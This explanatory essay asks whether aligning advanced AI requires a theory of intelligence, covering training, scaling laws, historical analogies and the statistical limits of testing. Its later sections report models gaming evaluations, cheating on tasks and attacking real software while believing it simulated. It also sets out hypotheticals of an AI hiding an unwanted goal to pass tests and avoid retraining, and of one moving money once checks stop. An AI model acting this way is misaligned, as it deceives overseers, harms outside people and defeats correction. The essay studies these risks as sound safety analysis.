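# Does aligning advanced AI require a theory of intelligence, and is there a universal one to find?

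## What do "understanding" and "aligning" an AI system mean, and how are they linked?

AI alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations nobody tested. Some researchers think that aligning advanced AI (systems that match or exceed skilled people at most intellectual work) requires a theory of intelligence. Such a theory would give a general account, ideally a mathematical one, of how capable systems form beliefs, choose actions and come to have goals. Others reply that engineers built current AI systems without such a theory and can align AI the same way, by testing it and correcting what goes wrong.

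### How a network gets its abilities

Developers build a modern AI system by training a neural network, rather than by writing out the rules for answering a question. A neural network is a stack of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight (the strength of that connection) and adds up the results. It then applies a simple function to the total, often one that turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged, and passes the result on. The network's response to an input depends on the weights, which are random at the start of training.

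Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what people supply: an architecture (how the neurons connect), data, a loss and a learning rule. The loss, L, is a single number that measures how badly the network does on the data. The usual learning rule is some form of gradient descent:

new weights = old weights − η × ∇L

The gradient ∇L has one number for each weight, which measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The number η sets the step size. Moving every weight a small step against its gradient lowers the loss, and the computer repeats this many times.

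A network with a single weight w shows how gradient descent works. The network outputs w × x, and its only training example pairs the input 2 with the answer 6. The loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)². At w = 1 the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The gradient is 4 × (2w − 6) = −16, so with a learning rate of η = 0.05 the weight moves to 1.8 and the loss drops to 5.76. One more step takes the weight to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. Further steps bring the weight closer to 3 without anyone solving the equation 2w = 6. Anyone can see from this one weight that the network is learning to multiply by three, but nobody can tell what a network with billions of weights has learned just by looking at them.

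Large models are trained in stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine it, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely and penalised ones less likely. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly.

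People can carry out all of these steps without knowing what computation the finished weights perform. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. Simon and colleagues stress that researchers can record every weight and every gradient, and they attribute the difficulty to complexity. Researchers also can't fully explain why the learning rule, gradient descent, works. Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher who works on mathematical theories of AI, told Petillo in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* that mathematicians have good theory for gradient descent when the loss surface is convex, roughly a single bowl. Gradient descent also works on neural networks, whose loss surfaces are not convex.

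### What counts as aligned

Capability is how well a system can achieve results, whatever the results are. A system can be capable without being aligned, as an example in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* shows. A programmer wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture, so he connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper. The robot took to driving backwards, which scored well on the measure he had set. Greater capability would have made it faster without stopping it from hitting the furniture.

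People use "alignment" for different aims, which affect how much theory they should expect to need. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, separate three. Task reliability means that a system does the jobs people give it. Social judiciousness means that its use does not create or worsen harmful trends in society. Takeover avoidance means that a powerful future system does not steer the world towards outcomes people would reject. Developers can mostly measure the behaviour that matters for task reliability. It is much less clear what to measure for takeover avoidance, which concerns what a system is optimising for, possibly while it hides this from its overseers. Jha and colleagues add that the aims can conflict. For example, reducing factual errors makes a model more reliable, but also more competent if its goals turn out to be bad.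 The definition at the top covers task reliability and takeover avoidance, and the argument over theory is mostly about takeover avoidance.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, quotes a common definition of alignment, on which an AI's goals, values and behaviour should match what its creators or operators intend. It acknowledges that scientists largely do not understand what coherent goals, if any, today's leading systems have, so current alignment research addresses only behaviour. This is the first link between understanding and aligning, since people who cannot say what a system's goals are have to judge it by what they have seen it do.

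### Four things one might understand

**Past behaviour.** Observers watch a system and extrapolate. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, proved that this has a limit even when the system is competent and the observers have perfect data. Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It knows exactly how each treatment turns out for ordinary patients, and it always picks the one it expects to do best. The hospital then wants to use it on patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a good level. Which treatment will it choose? Bellot and colleagues write down two internal models, call them A and B, that fit the ordinary data equally well. Working through their equations gives these chances of a good outcome:

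| Patients | Internal model | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A or B | 40% | 60% |
| On the second drug | A | 20% | 80% |
| On the second drug | B | 80% | 40% |

An AI with model A gives the new patients treatment 1, and an AI with model B gives them treatment 0. Three patients in five never have good blood pressure without the drug, so no observation shows how they would fare if they did, and the two models fill that gap in opposite ways. More data of the same kind would not show which model is right.

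Behaviour still narrows the possibilities. In this example, the AI's expected advantage for treatment 1 must lie between −40 and +80 percentage points, and Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition under which observers can rule out a choice. Ruling out choices tends to be easier when the new circumstances were common in the old data, and harder under distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which people trained or tested a system and those in which they use it.

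**The mechanisms inside one network.** Examining the medical AI's internals would show whether it runs on A or B. Interpretability research aims to do this by identifying what the parts of a trained network compute. Barez and colleagues call this work "mechanistic" only if it also intervenes on the internals, for instance by switching off a component to see whether the behaviour changes. Correlation alone is not enough. They also warn that many researchers assume understanding a system's mechanisms makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested. A finding about one network may also not apply to its successor.

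**How training produces mechanisms.** Simon and colleagues want a mathematical theory of how networks change during training, which they call learning mechanics. They compare it to physics, and interpretability to biology. Such a theory could cover networks that nobody has trained yet. The UK's AI Security Institute gives the safety motive in its *Learning Theory* research agenda. A model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely in a different setting, so researchers want to know which features of training determine how it generalises.

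**What all agents have in common.** An agent is a system that chooses actions that tend to bring about particular outcomes. Kosoy uses the word more narrowly, for a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world and uses them to make long-term plans. She means it to cover humans and any aliens as well as AI. Agent foundations is the research that looks for definitions and theorems at this level, mostly without experiments on present models. Such definitions are needed in practice. *Math for AI safety* (2026) observes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do, and there is no accepted mathematical way to turn that question into a measurement. The paper starts from two traditions. The first, from economics, treats an agent as a system that updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities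 given new evidence) and picks the action with the highest expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability). The second treats an agent as an active predictor. In both, the agent has a model of how the world works and expects its own actions to lead to particular futures.

Each kind of understanding applies more widely than the one before. Past behaviour supports predictions about the same system in familiar conditions, while a theorem about all agents would apply to a system built next decade by methods nobody has thought of. But the broader kinds probably provide less detail. We may learn little about humans, aliens or language models in particular from a theorem that covers all three.

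### Precise, universal, substrate-independent

How much a general theory could help alignment depends on how precise it is. *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (riceissa, 2020), which summarizes an earlier debate about agent foundations, defines a precise theory as one that still works two or more levels away from where it started. An imprecise theory works for one level at most. Theories in physics are the model for the precise kind, and theories in economics and psychology are the model for the imprecise kind. Research on ideal agents is two levels from its target, because it has to inform machine learning, which then has to produce the advanced system. If each link in a chain of reasoning is 90% likely to hold, independently of the rest, ten links all hold about 35% of the time, compared with 99% of the time if each link is 99.9% likely to hold. David Manheim, commenting on the essay, objected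 that every added level loses accuracy, even in physics, and that physicists do better because they can calculate how much they lose. On either view, people can build further reasoning on a precise theory without large errors piling up. Researchers disagree on whether a theory of intelligence can be that precise.

The essay also separates two easily confused goals. One is a theory good enough to build some agent that its makers understand from the ground up. The other is a theory that can predict what any agent will do, including a trained network nobody understands. Kosoy thinks the second is too ambitious. She cites Rice's theorem, which shows that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property. A theory would have to apply only to agents designed in certain ways.

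A feature of intelligence is universal if all sufficiently capable systems share it, however people designed or trained them. It is substrate-independent if it does not depend on the system's physical material. The attention mechanism of current language models, which weighs how relevant each word is to the others, is substrate-independent because it gives the same result on any chip, or when worked out by hand. It is not universal, since earlier networks recognised images well without it. A feature could also be universal but depend on the substrate. If intelligence required some physical process found only in certain materials, every capable system would share that process. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) tends towards this view by emphasising bodies and the physical properties of matter, though it stops well short of naming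 one required material. Anyone who hopes to study intelligence with mathematics alone, before the system exists, needs the relevant features to be both universal and substrate-independent.

### The argument

With the terms fixed, the case for seeking a theory runs as follows.

1. The alignment of advanced AI must hold in situations where testing is impossible or where nobody can undo a failure.
2. Confidence that it will hold there requires a theory of those aspects of intelligence that matter for directing a system.
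3. Those aspects are universal, so researchers can study them before the system exists.
4. Developers can build advanced AI without that theory.

Therefore the theory will not arrive as a by-product of building AI, and somebody must seek it deliberately.

Premise 1 has a precedent in Taylor et al. (2016), whose standard was a guarantee that a system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period, because in some uses one small mistake is a catastrophe. One can accept that this standard matters and still doubt that anyone can meet it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended use, and recommends continuous adaptation instead.

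The argument rests mostly on premise 2. The premise is about confidence, so it would still stand if a system turned out aligned by luck, or by methods that work for reasons nobody knows. Kosoy (2023) defends it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, arguing that experimental results do not extend safely to new scales and designs without an underlying theory. The Quanta column expresses doubt that anyone could insert goals into a superintelligent machine, as the usual takeover stories assume, because in humans goals and intelligence develop together. Even so, it concludes that alignment will require a scientific theory of intelligence. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith stops short of requiring a theory but says alignment may need a good deal of conceptual research that neither experiments nor formal methods can easily check. Those who reject premise 2 outright favour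 prosaic alignment, which means aligning systems built by present methods without first finding new principles of intelligence.

Premise 3 does not follow from premise 2. The missing theory might cover only gradient descent and the networks it produces, not brains or aliens. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that expectations about AI safety should draw on what is known about animal and human intelligence, which makes sense only if natural and artificial systems share something relevant. If they do not, premises 1 and 2 still imply that a theory is needed, but researchers may be unable to start work on it until the system, or one much like it, exists.

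Kosoy's example for premise 4 is evolution, a crude search that produced the human brain without understanding anything. Current practice also supports the premise. *Mechanist* (2026) describes AI development as speeding up and outpacing progress in understanding the underlying mechanisms.

### Which comes first

Premises 2 and 4 are separate claims, one about aligning AI and one about building it, so there are four possible cases.

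| | Theory needed to align advanced AI | Theory not needed to align it |
|---|---|---|
| **Theory needed to build advanced AI** | Theory comes before advanced AI, and may help to align it | Theory comes before advanced AI; alignment is a matter of engineering |
| **Theory not needed to build it** | Advanced AI can come before anyone knows how to align it | Neither waits for theory; testing has to keep up with capability |

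If building and aligning both need theory, nobody can build advanced AI by accident. This is the most reassuring case for someone who accepts premise 2, but the reassurance is limited because the two theories may differ. A complete theory of how to make a system plan well could leave open how to choose its goals. If only building needs theory, that theory still has to come first, but people concerned with alignment can leave it to the builders and work on tests and corrections.

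If neither understanding nor aligning an AI system requires a theory of intelligence, it hardly matters for safety when such a theory arrives. It matters more whether engineers can find and fix faults as fast as new capabilities create them.

In the remaining case, which the numbered argument describes, aligning advanced AI requires a theory but building it does not. Either the theory or advanced AI could come first, but advanced AI probably will unless somebody slows the building or speeds up the theory. Speeding up the theory could also bring advanced AI closer, because a theory that isn't needed for building it may still help. Simon and colleagues, for example, hope that learning mechanics will put safety work on rigorous foundations and also get better performance out of the same computing power.

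## Can advanced AI be built without a theory of intelligence?

Premise 4 holds that developers can build advanced AI without the theory they would need to align it. Early AI researchers mostly expected that they would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. In 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed the summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

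*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, an essay that is pessimistic about alignment, says that researchers in those decades tried and failed to develop a working theory of cognition. According to the essay, most people in AI have since given up trying to understand minds, and the fastest route to more powerful systems will probably continue to reveal little about how they work. One reader found this history odd because researchers can now study actual machine intelligence, whereas early theories were judged mostly by the status of whoever proposed them. That is a fair point about the evidence, but having systems to study doesn't by itself supply a theory, and premise 4 requires only that developers can do without one.

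### The prosaic forecast and the bitter lesson

*Prosaic AI Alignment*, a November 2016 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, discusses the possibility that developers might use existing methods to build "prosaic" AI, which could replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. Christiano put the chance of this above 10%. He reasoned that someone in 1990, if forced to describe a concrete way general AI might work, could easily have given 10–20% to the same family of methods. Since then, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well against approaches that require understanding how to think. If prosaic AI was possible at all, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years.

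Ten years later the forecast looks good, though some details differ. Christiano expected most of the ability to come from reinforcement learning. Developers instead got much of it from pre-training, in which networks learn to predict text, and added reinforcement learning afterwards. They also needed inventions, such as the transformer, a 2017 network design built around the attention mechanism. But its designers were trying to improve machine translation and did not derive it from a theory of intelligence.

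In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a similar lesson from 70 years of AI research. He argued that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Most computer chess researchers had tried to program an understanding of the game, but a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same happened in Go 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition contest sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. They lost to statistical models that used more computation and less human knowledge. Sutton explains that computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it overtake the rest.

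He argued against hand-built knowledge, which is not the same as theory. Search and learning are themselves ideas that people developed partly through mathematics. But he also claimed that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", which does bear on theory. He wanted researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about those contents and to build only the methods that can discover them. If he is right, a theory of how minds learn could still be simple, but a theory of what a particular mind believes or wants might not be.

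By late 2026, AI models can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have settled famous open problems in mathematics. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that developers use a variety of methods, but that these mostly harness intelligence that comes from "a much simpler and less interpretable process", training a predictor on a very large body of data. Simon and colleagues, who want a theory, agree that theory plays little role in day-to-day practice, but they list some pieces that developers already use. One is the rule that a network learns in almost the same way if developers double both the number of examples per training step and the step size, and halve the number of steps. Rules like this save money, but they don't explain what the network ends up doing.

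### Extrapolating without explaining

Developers can commit to a large training run without being able to explain why it will work, because they can predict its loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form of a scaling law:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss on text that the model has not seen, and C is the compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. C can also stand for the size of the model or the amount of data. L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches, and it is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers fit A and α to measurements, and the exponent α determines how quickly the loss falls as compute increases.

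In an influential 2020 study, Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured α for compute at about 0.05. At that value, if we ignore the floor, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, a drop of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. With a floor, only the part of the loss above it shrinks by 11%, so a loss of 3.0 with a floor of 1.0 falls to 2.78, a drop of only about 7%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the 2020 results similarly, saying that each doubling of the model or the dataset lowers the loss by only a few percent.

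The returns are small but regular, which makes forecasting possible. Suppose a developer trains three small models with 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 operations, and their losses above the floor are 2.00, 1.78 and 1.59. Each is 0.891 times the one before. Multiplying by 0.891 three more times gives a prediction of 1.12 for a model trained with 10^24 operations, a thousand times the compute of the largest trial. The calculation uses only compute and loss, without any reference to grammar, reasoning or goals.

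Researchers can improve such forecasts without explaining them. *Skaling* (2026) modifies a popular formula that predicts loss by adding a term for model size to a term for data. The formula omits the interaction between the two, which makes its predictions inaccurate at the edges of the tested range. Adding one exponent for this interaction cut extrapolation error by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

Fitted rules can also mislead. According to the 2020 study, developers with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained a series of models and found that both should grow about 3.2 times. By then developers had built models that were too large for their data. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a scaling law is a local description and not a universal theorem, because slopes differ between experimental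 conditions.

Trends over time are less dependable still. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had pre-trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of its own code kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Extending the earlier trend would have given badly wrong predictions. This does not contradict the scaling laws, which relate loss to compute for a given training recipe, not to dates. But a good explanation might help predict when a trend will stop holding, which a fitted line alone cannot do.

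Progress also comes from smaller training runs. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

Loss is also only a partial guide to what a system can do. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pre-training loss can forecast a model's strength after pre-training but is unaffected by the reinforcement learning that follows. Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among open-weight reasoning models with the same pre-training loss, scores on an index of many benchmarks rose about half as fast over time as the best scores overall. A good deal of the improvement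 therefore comes from something pre-training loss does not measure.

### Where the exponents come from

Nobody can yet derive the exponents for realistic systems. Simon and colleagues report that no framework robustly predicts them from the data and the network's design. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) adds that rigorous theory has only recently covered shallow networks that learn their own features, and does not yet cover the deep networks that developers use.

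The most concrete attempt so far concerns how loss falls with the amount of data. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Francesco Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) starts from two measurable facts about text. First, uncertainty about the next token (a word or part of a word) falls toward a floor as more of the preceding text is known, and the uncertainty above that floor shrinks as n^(−γ), where n is the number of preceding tokens. Second, the statistical link between two tokens weakens as n^(−β), where n is the distance between them.

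In a sample of P tokens, random noise hides any link weaker than about P^(−1/2). A model can therefore learn links only up to the distance n at which n^(−β) = P^(−1/2), which gives n = P^(1/(2β)). If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its loss above the floor is n^(−γ), or P^(−γ/(2β)), where β and γ both come from the text.

For a collection of simple stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which predicts an exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Both predictions agreed well with the learning curves of small models the team trained from scratch. But these tests covered links across a few tens of tokens, whereas leading systems learn from trillions of tokens and can process more than 100,000 at once.

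In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Yizhou Liu and Gore (2026) think the exponents depend on generic features of current networks and hardly at all on the details of the text. One such feature is the softmax, which turns a network's scores into probabilities and, in their account, gives an exponent of 1/3 for training time. When developers balance model size and data well, the loss above its floor falls with compute C as C^(−1/6), so ten times the compute removes about 32% of it. (The 11% above comes from a fit with no floor, so the two figures are not directly comparable.) Liu and Gore suggest that text statistics may govern early training and their own mechanism later training. That may be right, but researchers still disagree about whether the exponents depend on the text, so developers trained today's systems without a settled theory of the exponents.

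### Steam, flight, computers and reactors

Steam engines are the usual example of a technology that came before its science. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712. In the 1760s James Watt saved much of the fuel by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the main cylinder stayed hot. Sadi Carnot did not publish the first general theory of heat engines until 1824. In modern form, his result limits the efficiency of any heat engine to 1 − T_cold/T_hot, where both temperatures are measured from absolute zero. An engine that runs between boiling water (373 K) and a room (293 K) can turn at most 21% of the heat into work, whatever its design or working fluid. This is the kind of universal result hoped for in premise 3, and engineers built engines for more than a century without it. The comparison with AI fails in one important way, because Watt designed every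 part of his engine and knew what each was for, while nobody designs the weights of a neural network.

The Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published tables. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel and tested up to 200 model wings. They used the results to design a much better glider in 1902 and then a larger aircraft with an engine, which flew in 1903. The modern theory of lift was only just emerging and played no part in their work. In a comment on *AI as a science*, a reader stresses how much of the brothers' achievement was this patient collection of data. Their wind tunnel work is the closest precedent for scaling laws, because they tested small wings to predict how large ones would perform. But the tunnel measured lift and drag, which were exactly what they needed to know, while AI developers predict the loss and have to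 wait for the finished model to find out much of what it can do.

Some researchers in agent foundations hope for a theory of agents with the reach of Alan Turing's theory of computation. Turing showed in 1936 that a single imaginary machine could carry out any step-by-step calculation, given the right instructions. His theory came before the first general-purpose electronic computers, which engineers built in the 1940s, but it wasn't necessary for designing or building a programmable computer. Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose mechanical computer a century before Turing's paper, though he never completed it, and Konrad Zuse finished a working programmable computer in Berlin in 1941 without knowing the paper. Turing's theory was needed to prove that no machine can answer certain questions, which engineers could not have established by building more machines.

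The first nuclear reactor is stronger evidence for the need for theory. By early 1939 physicists knew that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, and they soon confirmed that the nucleus releases more neutrons when it splits. Whether a chain reaction sustains itself depends on k, the average number of those neutrons that go on to split another nucleus. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago measured smaller piles of uranium and graphite, calculated how large a pile would need to be for k to pass 1, and in December 1942 built one that behaved as they expected. It is hard to imagine anyone stacking hundreds of tons of purified graphite without a theory, since a smaller stack would have produced no useful power to encourage them. The theory still had gaps, and the designers of the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, did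 not foresee that xenon, a product of fission, would absorb its neutrons and make it lose power soon after it started in 1944.

Four cases are too few to show how often theory comes first, and anyone can choose examples to suit their side, but the difference between steam engines and nuclear reactors is still useful. A crude steam engine pumps some water, so its makers can improve it step by step, while a reactor that is too small does almost nothing. AI has been more like the steam engine. Small language models are somewhat useful and larger ones more so, so developers can keep improving them without knowing what they will end up with.

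### Could present methods still stall?

Some researchers doubt that scaling up current methods will produce human-level intelligence. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has argued for years that text prediction won't get there, and that AI needs a different design that learns how the physical world behaves. Scaling laws also give reason for doubt. If loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.05, each further 11% reduction takes ten times as much compute as the one before. The supply of text is also finite, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* describes a shift from training limited by compute to training limited by data.

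Cagnetta and colleagues say their formula may imply a limit, because the statistics of the text would determine how fast present networks can learn from it. But in some artificial languages, an older design called a convolutional network learns from less data than a transformer. The researchers suggest that undiscovered designs and learning algorithms might have better exponents for real language. A theory might be the quickest way to find them.

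Progress shows no sign of stalling so far. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) takes OpenAI's figures as evidence that pre-training is still improving. Liu and Gore also dispute the worry about data, arguing that the number of training steps may matter more than the amount of unique text. If so, developers could make progress by reusing good data.

Even a stall would not refute premise 4, because doubters would also have to show that trial and error, which found much of the present method, cannot find the next one. Trial and error could fail if some part of intelligence worked like a chain reaction, with no benefit until all the pieces were in place. Evolution, Kosoy's example for premise 4, is evidence against this. It could not plan ahead, so it must have reached human intelligence through a long series of simpler brains that already worked. But it took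 hundreds of millions of years, and if developers had to search as blindly, finding a theory might well be faster.

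## Why might alignment need theory if building AI does not?

Developers improve an AI system by training it, measuring how well it does and changing whatever did badly. Even if this method improves capability without a theory, some people doubt that it will work for alignment, because alignment failures come to light differently from capability failures.

Suppose a company wants an AI system to keep its accounts. If the system misreads invoices during a trial, somebody notices the errors in the books and the developers train it further. Now suppose it reads invoices perfectly, but training has given it the goal of making the books balance by any available means. During the trial, it cannot make payments and an accountant checks every entry, so it can only balance the books by keeping them honestly, and the unwanted goal doesn't affect its behaviour. Later, the company lets it make payments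 and stops checking its entries, so it can cover a discrepancy by moving money between accounts. A longer trial under the same conditions would not have exposed the goal, because the system still could not have moved money.

As AI systems become more capable, their remaining alignment failures may also get harder to find, even though they have fewer capability failures. A system that cannot add will not pass an arithmetic test by trying to look competent. But a system with an unwanted goal might pass an alignment test by behaving well, if it can work out that bad behaviour would lead its developers to retrain it.

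There are exceptions on both sides. Rare software bugs can go unnoticed for years, and many alignment failures show up early, like the robot vacuum that drove backwards or the AI agents that developers still catch cheating on tests. But the argument needs only one important class of failures that tests miss. The existence of such a class would support premise 1, which says that alignment must hold where testing is impossible or nobody can undo a failure. But it would not establish premise 2, because something other than a theory of intelligence might justify confidence in those situations.

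### What a clean test record proves

Take the best case for testing, in which the tests are independent and closely resemble real use. If the system fails with probability p each time, it passes 3,000 tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^3000. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

After n clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is approximately 3/n, so 3,000 clean tests give a bound of about 0.1%. If people then use the system 10 million times a day, a 0.1% failure rate means 10,000 failures a day. The true rate might be far lower, or even zero, but the tests do not rule out 0.1%. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about 30 million clean tests.

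If nobody can undo a failure, operators need to keep the chance of even one low. Suppose a system will make N critical decisions and its operators want a 99% chance that it gets them all right. Then p, the chance of failure on each decision, can be at most about 0.01/N, and by the same approximation they need about 300 × N realistic tests without a failure. For a thousand decisions, that is 300,000 tests.

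Engineers often need far fewer tests than this because they know how a device works. A calculator's designers know that the same circuit handles every addition, so they can learn a great deal from a few well-chosen sums without testing every pair of numbers. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about the weights of a large neural network.

The bound also depends on the tests resembling real use. Let t(s) be the share of tests that involve situation s, u(s) the share of real uses that do, and f(s) the chance of failure in that situation. If no situation is more than r times as common in use as in testing, then

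failure rate in use = Σ u(s) × f(s) ≤ r × Σ t(s) × f(s) = r × failure rate in tests

With r = 10, the bound of 0.1% becomes 1%. If some situation arises in use but never in tests, no finite r works. The bound then doesn't cover that situation, and the system might fail every time it arises.

Tests can miss rare failures even without any shift. Suppose one use in 10,000 gives the system an opportunity to steal without anyone noticing, and it always takes that opportunity. If the 3,000 tests are a fair sample of real use, the probability that none of them includes such an opportunity is 0.9999^3000, or 74%. In that case, the system would pass and then steal 1,000 times a day. Testers can look for such cases deliberately, but only if they think of them.

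The inequality also assumes that the system is as likely to fail in a given situation during a test as in use. That can be false if the system can distinguish tests from use.

### Systems that recognise a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the conditions of an official emissions test and fully activated the pollution controls only under those conditions. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More of the same laboratory tests would have produced more good results. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road.

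An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes "evaluation awareness" as models recognising an evaluation and altering their behaviour as a result. In December 2026, its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that in one test a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs. Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, found that several Chinese models also detect safety tests and adjust their behaviour, as Constantin describes in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

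A model that suspects it is being tested might still behave exactly as it would otherwise. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this "evaluation invariance" and argues that it matters more than awareness. Anthropic had already used interpretability tools on transcripts from automated audits of Mythos 5.2, and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three recent models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or whether it changed for better or worse.

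In a quick experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. That line cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but cheating by the older Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task and peralice calls it tentative, but it is what one would expect if the newer model were better at using clues that it is in a test. A developer who saw only the 7% figure would badly underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats without the clue.

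Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured had a large effect, improving its behavior if the stated objective was correct and worsening it if the objective was wrong. The models that most often stated a wrong guess about the objective had the largest gaps. A test that makes a model look worse than it is may be less dangerous than one that makes it look better, but in both cases the test score differs from the failure rate in use. The method also offers some hope to people who reject premise 2, because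 it measures the gap without any theory of intelligence. But it needs records of real use, so it cannot cover situations that have not happened yet.

Models can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during an AISI evaluation of hacking skills, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software that belonged to real people outside the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. So even a model that behaved badly only when it believed nothing was at stake could do real damage.

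Newer models behaved better in this kind of test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested. Both explanations fit the test results but imply different behavior outside the tests, as internal models A and B of the medical AI do.

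Anthropic's case for confidence relies heavily on experience. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) judges it very unlikely that its models have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown. It gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the particular training processes Anthropic used, and the results of its alignment assessment. None of these is a theory of intelligence. The limitations Anthropic lists include the possibilities that a model's tendencies change suddenly with scale and that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes. Anyone who accepts premise 2 would say that a theory has to deal with exactly these limitations.

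### The first attempt that matters

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did much of the early work in agent foundations, extends the argument in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). He considers an AI that can do scientific research on its own and could use that research to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. Its developers could never have tested how it behaves when that advantage is really within reach.

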